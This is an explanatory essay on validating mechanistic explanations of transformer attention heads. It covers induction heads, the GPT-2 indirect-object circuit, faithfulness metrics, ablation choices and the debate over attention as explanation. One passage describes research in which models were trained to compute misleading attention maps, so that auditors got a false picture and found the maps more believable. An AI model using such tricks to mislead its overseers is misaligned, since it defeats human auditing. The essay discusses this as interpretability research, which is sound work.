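# Can studies with human participants validate mechanistic explanations of attention in AI models?

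## What attention heads do and what an explanation of them claims

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Most current models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which components called attention heads carry information from one place in the text to another. Each head computes which earlier positions to read from and what to copy from them.

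Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what individual attention heads do. They aim for a mechanistic explanation, an account of which internal components produce a behaviour and by what steps. They mostly check these explanations with internal metrics, which are scores they compute from the model alone, such as the accuracy it loses when they remove a head. Whether experiments with human participants could add anything depends on the claims in the explanation, and an explanation of one head usually contains several.

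### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The same word can be split in different ways. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph splits into "R" and "alph". The model then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

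A stack of layers revises these vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream, and they treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. A standard layer has two parts. The attention module, made of several heads working in parallel, moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream:

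vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the components have written up to that point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this sum, but leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and leave the rest in place.

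### One head, step by step

Take a head that is updating position i, and write x(j) for the residual-stream vector at position j.

1. At each position the head multiplies x(j) by three learned matrices. This gives a query q(j) = W_Q x(j), a key k(j) = W_K x(j) and a value v(j) = W_V x(j). They are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers.
2. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i with the key at every position up to and including i, and divides it by √d, where d is the length of a key. The result is the attention score s(i, j). Later positions stay out of reach, since the model has to predict them.
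3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up.
5. It multiplies that sum by a fourth matrix, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

Most papers compress the softmax and the weighted sum into one line. In the notation of Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, it reads:

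Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then passes on 0.67 of the value at the top-scoring position, 0.24 of the next and 0.09 of the last. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights. Raising one score also lowers the weights of the other positions. If the top score rises from 2 to 4, its weight rises to 0.94 and the middle position's weight falls to 0.05, although the middle score is still 1.

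### Where a head reads and what it writes

The query and key matrices determine which positions an attention head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it does with the information there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They justify the separation with a thought experiment in which one runs the model once to record every attention weight, then again with those weights held fixed. In a transformer that has only attention layers, the second run's output is a linear function of the input tokens, so all the complexity of choosing where to read is confined to the first run.

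The split affects a model's behaviour. In a model with a single attention layer, one head may raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head reads from "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", then promotes both "mind" and "bay", because what it writes does not depend on which of the two tokens is current. It must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind, which someone looking only at the outputs would have little reason to expect.

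A picture of attention weights shows which tokens a head reads from but not what information it writes, which is one reason researchers have long disputed whether such weights explain a prediction at all.

### The induction head

The best-studied head is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Given the sequence A B C D A B, it promotes C.

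A head cannot do this by comparing tokens directly, because the second B would match the first B rather than the position after it, which is the one the model needs. In the version that Elhage and colleagues traced in a two-layer model, an earlier head, called a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the residual stream of the next position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
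|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B |
| Written by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | D | A |
| Matches a query for B | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

At position 6, the induction head forms a query from B. Its keys come from the previous-token head's output, so the query matches position 3, where the token is C. The head reads C and raises its logit. If the model then outputs C, the same steps lead it to predict D.

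*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a second mechanism that gives the same result. The earlier head finds the duplicate, here the first B, and records its position. The induction head then uses that position to form its query and reads from the position just after it. The earlier head's output feeds the query in this mechanism, whereas it feeds the keys in the first. Both mechanisms make the same predictions on this sequence, so someone who saw only the model's outputs could not tell which one it used.

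Both versions need two attention layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this requirement by altering the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which makes the preparatory head unnecessary. One-layer models ordinarily never show the sudden improvement in using context that deeper models show early in training. With the alteration, one-layer models showed this improvement too, and deeper models showed it sooner.

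For large models, where tracing matrices by hand is impractical, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties. It must attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They measure both on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that phrases memorised in training cannot help the model. In GPT-2 small, an older, much-studied model, Ji-An and colleagues found several heads that fit the matching pattern well. The clearest one attended mostly to the start-of-sequence marker during the first pass through the sequence, and during the second pass mostly to the token that had followed the current one the first time.

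### Breaking down a single attention score

The definition of an induction head specifies what it does on random tokens. On real text, a researcher may want to know why a head attended to one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces QK attributions, a method for answering that question.

The method starts by rewriting the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. A feature is a direction in the stream that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out, and to which researchers give a description such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Suppose the stream at the query position is the sum of features f(1), f(2) and so on with strengths a(1), a(2), and the stream at the key position is the sum of features g(1), g(2) with strengths b(1), b(2). Apart from the scaling constant,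 the attention score is then

score = Σ a(m) b(n) · f(m)ᵀ W_QK g(n) + terms for biases and reconstruction error

where the sum runs over all pairs of a query-side and a key-side feature, and W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices. Mathematicians call such an expression bilinear: with one side held fixed, it is linear in the other. If the strength of one query-side feature doubles, every term that contains it doubles. With two features on each side there are four terms, and a score of 2 might break down (the numbers are invented) into 1.3, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads off which pairs account for the score.

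Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The heads that carried "Sally" forward responded to any name and, more narrowly, to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this account, they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features at "Sally", but only in the part of the computation that determines where those heads read. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. In a longer example with "Aunt Mary Sue", matches on "Mary" and on the aunt-or-uncle feature contributed separately to the attention score.

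The match here depends partly on what kind of thing "Sally" is, so the rule about repeated tokens doesn't fully describe it. The method explains only a score, while the weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions, and the researchers still have to look for important suppressing effects by hand. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate for the ones under intervention.

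### Ablation, patching, faithfulness and plausibility

Suppressing a feature is one form of intervention. Two others recur throughout this literature.

Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with a neutral value, to see what changes. The crudest version sets the output to zero. The rest of the network may never receive that value in normal operation, so some researchers use the component's average output instead.

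Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to test that state's causal effect. Given A B C D A B, the model should predict C, and given A B E D A B, it should predict E. Researchers can then repeat the first run, replacing the induction head's output at the last position with its output from the second run. If that output carries the answer, the prediction should shift from C towards E. A common measure of the shift, given by Barez and colleagues, is the change that patching produces divided by the whole difference between the two runs. If the probability of E is 0.02 in the first run, 0.82 in the second and 0.62 after patching, then patching recovers 0.60 of the 0.80 difference, or 75 per cent. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two runs hardly differ.

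Researchers use both interventions to assess faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what causes the model's behaviour. For a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them, faithfulness can also mean the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces. A circuit is necessary if ablating it worsens the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when researchers neutralise everything else. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient at once, and a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

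Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation that a sentiment classifier relies on emotionally charged words seems right to almost anyone, even if those words have no effect on the output. Kadem and Zheng stress that a faithful explanation can also seem implausible, since a model may solve a problem in a way that people find strange. Kamath and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. They expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of that. Instead, some heads responded directly to a match between "banana" and the stated colour, others responded to a mismatch, and intervening on the inputs to these heads changed the answer from "yes" to "no".

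### Five claims in one explanation

An explanation such as "This is an induction head, and it is why the model repeats names correctly" can contain five different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

**The head causes an effect.** For induction heads, the modest form of this claim is that they make the model continue repeated sequences. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model of 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little damage, which makes the result persuasive. The claim would have been weakened if zeroing the random heads had done as much damage, or if zeroing the induction heads had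 done none, although in the second case other heads might have taken over. The ambitious form, that induction heads produce most of a model's ability to predict better as a text goes on, is harder to establish. Olsson and colleagues rate their own evidence for it as strong and causal in small attention-only models and as correlational in large ones.

**The label describes what the head responds to.** This claim means that "finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes its successor" covers the head's activity on ordinary text as well as on random tokens. Strong responses to text without any repetition would count against it, and Olsson and colleagues report some. One of their induction heads also attends to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. On the random-token test, it scores 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying, compared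 with 0.75 and 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Another head, given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", puts about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues propose a broader label, that the head completes a pattern from something *similar* to the current token. This label fits the cases better but is harder to refute, unless somebody fixes in advance what counts as similar.

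**A person who reads the explanation can predict the model's output.** How well they can do this is called simulatability. The induction rule looks promising here because it predicts mistakes. In the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". As induction heads formed during training, the model got worse at predicting "Potter" because it now predicted "Dursley" again. But a word like "the" may have been followed by a dozen different words in the same text, and a reader cannot tell from the rule alone which one the model will predict. The claim fails if people who have read the explanation predict new outputs no better than people who have not. Barez and colleagues define the benefit of an explanation as the difference in accuracy between these two groups.

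**The head works like a human faculty.** Olsson and colleagues named induction heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, and Ji-An and colleagues liken them to human episodic memory. Such a claim would lose support if the head and the faculty behaved differently under conditions where a theory of the faculty makes a definite prediction, or if heads with quite different functions resembled the faculty just as closely.

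**The explanation helps someone do a job.** If an engineer's model keeps putting the wrong surname after "Mrs" in letters, knowing about induction heads might lead her to check the earlier names in the prompt. An application-grounded evaluation tests whether an explanation helps real users do their real task. If engineers with the explanation fix no more errors than engineers without it, the claim that it helps is false for that job, even if the explanation describes the head accurately.

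One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. Someone who is told that "the model tends to repeat phrases it has already seen" will predict many outputs correctly without having heard of an attention head, whichever of the two induction mechanisms the model contains. Their success would therefore be little evidence about the model's internal steps. Similarly, an ablation can show that a head matters without showing whether anyone can use that knowledge.

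There are three views of human studies, each of which prioritizes a different claim. The first is that only interventions inside the model can decide whether a mechanistic explanation is right, because the explanation is about causes, and people's reactions to it show how plausible it seems. The second is that an explanation is meant to help the people who use it, so researchers have to test it on them. The third is that data on human cognition can be evidence about what a component does, if the comparison between the attention head and humans is precise enough that the data could prove it wrong.

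## The case for testing explanations inside the model

The ordinary way to test a causal claim is to change the supposed cause and see whether the effect changes. This is unusually easy to do in neural networks, because a researcher can run the same text with and without one attention head and compare the two outputs exactly.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain the view using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. For a model that refuses some requests, a researcher on the lowest rung finds out whether the activity in some layer differs between the requests it refuses and those it answers. On the middle rung, she changes that activity and sees whether the model refuses more or less often. On the top rung, she takes one request that the model answered and works out whether a particular change would have made it refuse. Evidence from one rung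 does not support a claim on a higher one. For example, being able to predict refusal from a layer's activity doesn't show that the layer produces it. Readers' approval of an explanation isn't evidence on any rung, because it doesn't measure the model.

### Why human agreement cannot show faithfulness

The best-known argument for keeping human judgement out comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models. Laid out as premises, it runs as follows:

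1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person would need to know independently what process led to the model's output.
2. People don't know. If they understood the model, nobody would need the explanation.
3. For the same reason, nobody can write out the correct explanations in advance to serve as an answer key.
4. People who rate an explanation anyway are reporting its plausibility.
5. Their ratings should therefore play no part in a test of faithfulness.

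Jacovi and Goldberg leave premise 1 implicit. They also object to scoring explanations against human annotations of the right answer, because an explanation has to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but annotators have marked income as the relevant fact. An explanation that wrongly pointed to income would then score better than a faithful one.

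They also reject testing whether people do better at a task when they have the explanation. A system could highlight words in the input as the supposed reasons for the model's answer, but choose random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and they would perform better with the system than without it, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model used. Any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will produce some benefit of this kind.

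In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because she believes she knows the model's reasons.

I find the argument strong against ratings, but it doesn't rule out every use of human participants. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list a test of simulatability, called forward simulation, among the existing tests of faithfulness. It scores participants on whether they predict the model's output correctly, so premise 4 doesn't apply. The highlighting trick would still defeat a careless version, though. On a yes-or-no question, a participant who knows the right answer, and has learned that commas signal a mistake, can predict the model's output every time.

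### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers learned to distrust convincing explanations partly through a debate in 2019. The debate was mostly about text classifiers built on recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time. An attention layer near the end gave each word or sentence a weight before the classifier made its decision. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the decision.

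Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this practice with two experiments. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to their work, describes both. In one, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with other measures of importance, such as the gradient, which gives the change in the output for a small change in the input. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) reports that the two did not necessarily correlate strongly. In the other experiment, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model fixed and searched for different attention weights that would alter its prediction as little as possible. They found very different weights that gave equivalent predictions. They argued that if two incompatible heat maps fit the same decision, neither can be taken as an explanation of it.

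In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested the weaker claim that attention weights identify which inputs to the attention layer matter to the output. In models that assigned topics to questions or star ratings to reviews, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the decision changed. They then did the same with a randomly chosen weight.

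Removing the largest weight nearly always shifted the model's probabilities more than removing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But in the main model, across four datasets, 84 to 90 per cent of documents kept their label whichever of the two weights was removed. Only about 8 to 12 per cent changed label when the largest weight was removed but not when the random one was. Serrano and Smith suspect that many documents contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify them.

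They therefore also removed weights cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradient often did better. In 10 of the 16 models that processed words in context before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention for over half of the test documents. So attention carried some information about importance, but it was a poor guide on its own.

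Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that attention might provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so the existence of a rival heat map does not by itself refute it. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and varied each weight freely, creating combinations the model would never have produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention, and proposed a simple diagnostic network for checking a set of weights. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the adversarial weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. The learned weights therefore held some information that arbitrary substitutes lacked.

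Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace mainly assumed that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must be reasoning similarly, and so should receive similar explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they use the same process. Neither assumption is safe. The two mechanisms for an induction head contradict the second, because they give the same predictions by different steps.

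In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi and colleagues (2019) removed the objection about artificial weights by manipulating attention through training, so that the finished model itself computed the misleading weights. Someone auditing such a model by looking at its attention would get a false picture of what it relied on. In one comparison, people found the attention maps from this training *more* believable as explanations of the output. This is the most direct support for Jacovi and Goldberg's fourth premise, because training designed to mislead increased human approval.

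Some researchers responded by redesigning attention so that its weights would better reflect importance, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several such attempts. Others kept the heat map and added a test. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case. Its designers delete the sentences with the highest attention to see whether the prediction changes.

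Evidence from current transformers gives little reason to return to the plain heat map. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions that forbid a model to use a certain word. On the prompts with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, "Do not" received 0.6 per cent of the attention whether the model obeyed or not. The forbidden word itself received 1.1 per cent in failures and 1.2 per cent in successes. Someone looking at these averages could not have told whether the model had obeyed, although averaging over many heads could hide a difference in a few of them.

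Researchers have also tested attention heads by removing them. Kadem and Zheng describe a 2019 study in which Michel and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most contributed little. The heads with the strongest attention were not necessarily the most important.

### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of testing by intervention is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which two people appear and one then gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads carry out roughly this procedure.

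| Heads | Where they act | What they read | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | pass information about the name to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | the second "John" | the first "John" | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | provide the same signal by another route |
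| S-inhibition | the final "to" | the second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | copy the name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | the final "to" | "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they read |
| Backup name mover | the final "to" | varies from head to head | copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The "S" stands for the subject of the second clause, here John. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

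Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen destination. This separates the head's direct effect on the destination from its effects through other heads. When the destination was the final logits, patching three late heads caused large drops in the model's preference for "Mary". On average, these heads put 59 per cent of their attention on the correct name. To check that the heads copy the names they attend to, they passed the vectors for individual names through each head's value and output matrices. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

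Wang and colleagues then looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". When they patched the connection from four earlier heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John", and they identified these four as the S-inhibition heads. Further experiments separated two signals that these heads send, one identifying the repeated name and the other its position. The position signal had the larger effect.

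To calculate the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues use the difference between the logits of the two names. In the whole model this averages 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Then they ablate everything outside the circuit. They replace each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three different names. The average preserves the fact that a name belongs in a given place but removes the information about which name it is. The circuit on its own comes within 0.46 of the full model's difference:

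faithfulness = (3.56 − 0.46) / 3.56 ≈ 87 per cent

What remains is a difference of 3.10, enough to make "Mary" about 22 times as probable as "John".

Wang and colleagues did not treat this score as sufficient, because they had discovered by accident that the model contains redundant parts. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the backup heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. A researcher who relied on that ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. Redundancy also means that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which can do the whole job, a circuit that omits one of them would still be perfectly faithful.

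They therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. This held when they removed random sets of heads, or all the heads of one kind. But when they searched for damaging sets, they found some that left the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, nearly the whole of the original effect. A cruder circuit without the backup or negative heads also came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so the faithfulness score would give no reason to prefer the fuller explanation.

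The explanation did lead to a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence contained an extra "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the increase wasn't caused by the additional text alone. They admit that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

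### How the score changes with the ablation

The 87 per cent depends on many small decisions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with different ones. They varied three main choices:

- They replaced a head's output for every later component, or only for particular later components. Changing particular connections gave substantially higher scores.
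- They used an average value, or a value from another prompt. The value from another prompt gave lower scores.
- They ablated at every token position, or spared the positions named in the circuit. Ablating everywhere gave lower scores.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent, which means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the whole model does, and others gave scores below zero, which means it favours the wrong name. The combination that best matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues describe it had a median score well over 100 per cent.

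The score also depends on whether a researcher averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, while the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100 per cent. Scoring each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matches the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts, and a few extreme prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

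Miller and colleagues traced one cause of conflicting results to the type of ablation, meaning the value a researcher substitutes for a signal inside the model. They used a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because it had been compiled by a program rather than trained. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections supplies only information about position, which is the same in every prompt. If a researcher replaces that signal with its value from another prompt, nothing changes, and the connection appears unnecessary. If she replaces it with zero, the model loses the information, and the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, because the first replacement tests whether the signal differs between prompts and the second tests whether the model needs the signal at all. Three automatic methods for finding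 circuits had seemed to fail on this model, but all three recovered the right circuit once Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation to find the circuit and to define the correct answer.

Better internal testing can fix most of these problems. A researcher who describes a circuit in terms of connections and positions should test it on those connections and positions, and can report how much the score varies across prompts as well as its average. Other choices, such as the type of ablation, depend on what the explanation is supposed to cover. Zero ablation is appropriate if the explanation covers how GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next, and mean ablation if it covers only the choice between the names. The researcher has to state which of these she is explaining for the score to have a definite meaning.

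### Rival circuits with equal scores

Even with the ablation fixed, several circuits may do equally well. *Case Study*, an unsigned online assessment of the indirect-object circuit, reports that Méloux and colleagues (2025) found other circuits for the same task that were comparably faithful but used different heads. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues also found that scores from single inputs vary so much that changing the prompts or the settings of a search can change the circuit it finds.

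How serious this is depends on why the rival circuits exist. Both may operate in the normal model, as in Wang and colleagues' example of a duplicated mechanism, and then each explanation is true but incomplete. Or one may operate only after an ablation, as the backup name movers mostly do, and then its explanation describes the damaged model. To help tell these cases apart, a researcher can ablate one circuit's distinctive heads in the full model, see which heads take over, and check whether they were already contributing before the ablation. *Case Study* also points out that Wang and colleagues both found and tested their circuit mainly by patching, and recommends an independent method, such as identifying the circuit from the model's weights.

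But some rival explanations may fit the results of every test that anyone can run. Joshi and colleagues treat this as normal in causal inference, where evidence often narrows the possibilities to a group of explanations rather than a single one. In that case, the evidence justifies the claim that these heads are sufficient for the behaviour on these prompts, but not the claim that they are the mechanism.

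### When the higher score belongs to the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is reliable by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness based on how closely its output probabilities matched the intact model's when everything outside the circuit was replaced. They also measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model on new prompts or, for a task about comparing years, how often its answer was acceptable. They call a pair misranked when the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on the new prompts.

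They first edited published circuits at random, so that any misranking could not be due to a search method. The score misranked circuits in all 14 tasks they tried. They then used four automatic search methods. On four tasks in pretrained language models, with replacement values taken from other prompts, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. The average loss in those misranked pairs was small, between 0.9 and 2 percentage points. The loss was far larger with some other replacements. With zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs of edited year-comparison circuits, which is worse than chance, and the average loss in the misranked pairs was 25.5 points.

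Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements. The heads inside a circuit normally receive signals from the heads outside it, and an ablation changes those signals. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates unnatural inputs. To test this, they selected 100 clear misrankings and restored some of the intact model's signals around both circuits in each pair. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 of those, restoring about 5 per cent of the eligible groups of connections was enough. They allowed up to 50 attempts per case, which makes success more likely, but each restoration also had to work on new prompts. I think this is good evidence that replacements cause some misrankings, but it doesn't show how often they do so outside the selected cases.

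Geng and colleagues acknowledge a limit of the study. The "better" circuit in a pair is the one that behaves more like the model, but a circuit can give the model's answers through a different mechanism, so the better one may still be wrong. They also measured that behaviour by replacing signals from outside the circuit. The published circuits varied widely on this measure. The indirect-object circuit gave the model's answer on 99 per cent of new prompts, whereas a circuit for completing documentation in Python code did so on only 34 per cent.

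Any remedy for this fault in the internal tests will also have to be internal, because asking people which circuit they find more convincing would not reveal which one had received unnatural signals. Researchers can already compare circuits on new prompts and under several kinds of replacement, but nobody yet knows how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it. Restoring the signals does not solve this, since they may carry information that the circuit could not have computed by itself.

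### Testing what a head is supposed to do

A circuit score concerns a group of components, but researchers also assign roles to single heads. They usually do this because removing the head damages a behaviour, its activity carries information about the task, and restoring that activity repairs the damage. Quirke's study tests whether these findings together justify the stronger claim that the head holds a reusable instruction, such as "add", which a researcher could move to another prompt.

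He examined three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparison, digit, date and time problems. One of his most favourable cases was time arithmetic in the model Qwen.

| Property | What Quirke did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | removed a set of five heads | the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other tasks |
| Decodability | tried to read the type of problem from such sets | correct for 77 to 91 per cent of prompts in Qwen |
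| Repair | removed the leading head, then restored its activity while the model read the prompt | undid 82 per cent of the damage |
| Transfer | moved that head's activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt | the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but a control rose by 1.338 |

A fall of 1.875 in log-probability cuts the probability to less than a sixth, so the heads matter. The transfer result would also look like a success without the control. In the control, the activity came from another prompt with the same computation as the target, so there was no new instruction to transfer, yet the corresponding score rose even more. The patch must have carried over something broader about the source prompt. Quirke reports eight cases, across the three models, in which restoring a head or set of heads during the prompt repaired most of the damage, but none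 of them showed a clean transfer.

One explanation is that the method can't detect transfer even when it is possible. Quirke checked this with a vector that other researchers had shown to carry a task from one prompt to another. When he added it to a Qwen prompt that left the task open, success rose from 26.7 to 80 per cent. When the prompt explicitly asked for a different task, the same vector had no effect. In a small model he trained himself, he could override an explicit instruction in only one of three training runs. He ran the full set of controls on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. His results therefore show that the four properties don't always occur together. They don't rule out that some head in these models holds a portable instruction, and he doesn't claim that they do.

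More internal testing could fill most of these gaps, but Quirke's study also exposes a problem in how researchers describe their findings. A head in Qwen mattered for time arithmetic, but there was no support for the claim that it contained the instruction to add times. Calling it an "addition head" could easily lead someone from the first claim to the second.

### What the names of heads imply

Wang and colleagues' label "name mover" suggests more than their copying test established. The test showed that these heads copy names far better than an average head does, but not that they copy names better than they copy other words. If they copied "London" or "purple" equally well, the label would be misleading even though every ablation result would still hold. *Case Study* raises the similar concern that the label suggests a more general function, when the evidence covers only what these heads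 do to the logits of names on one kind of prompt. An internal test could settle the matter by repeating the copying measurement on cities and colours, but only after someone has specified which words a name mover should fail to copy.

The induction heads in the same circuit help signal where the first "John" was. They match the standard definition of an induction head on random tokens, so a reader who knew only the label would expect them to promote "went" after the second "John", because "went" followed the first one. Wang and colleagues tested the heads' role by patching the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Changing the position information reduced the logit difference nearly as much as patching the S-inhibition heads that receive it. Changing the name while keeping the positions the same had almost no effect. The label "induction head" is accurate here, but it omits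 the part of the head's behaviour that explains why the model answers "Mary".

In Qwen, Quirke found a head whose removal damaged arithmetic so selectively that "arithmetic head" would have seemed a natural name. Restoring its activity while the model read the problem repaired only 2 per cent of the damage. The head acted mainly while the model was producing the answer, and further tests showed that the damage to the model's exact output wasn't specific to arithmetic.

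In each of these cases, an internal test can check a prediction that a researcher has derived from the label, but it can't show which predictions other people will derive. Finding out whether engineers who read "name mover" expect the head to ignore cities, for example, takes an experiment with participants. Terms from psychology, such as "memory", imply a theory of what the component should do, so they also require evidence of construct validity, meaning that the measurements capture the property the term refers to.

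## The case for testing explanations on people, and how to build such a test

A printout of every parameter in a model would be a completely faithful explanation of it, because it contains everything needed to work out any output, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) use this extreme case in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* to show that an entirely accurate explanation can still fail. They also describe the opposite failure, in which an explanation is easy to understand but gives people a false idea of how the model works. A faithfulness score can detect this second failure, but it can't detect that an accurate explanation is unreadable.

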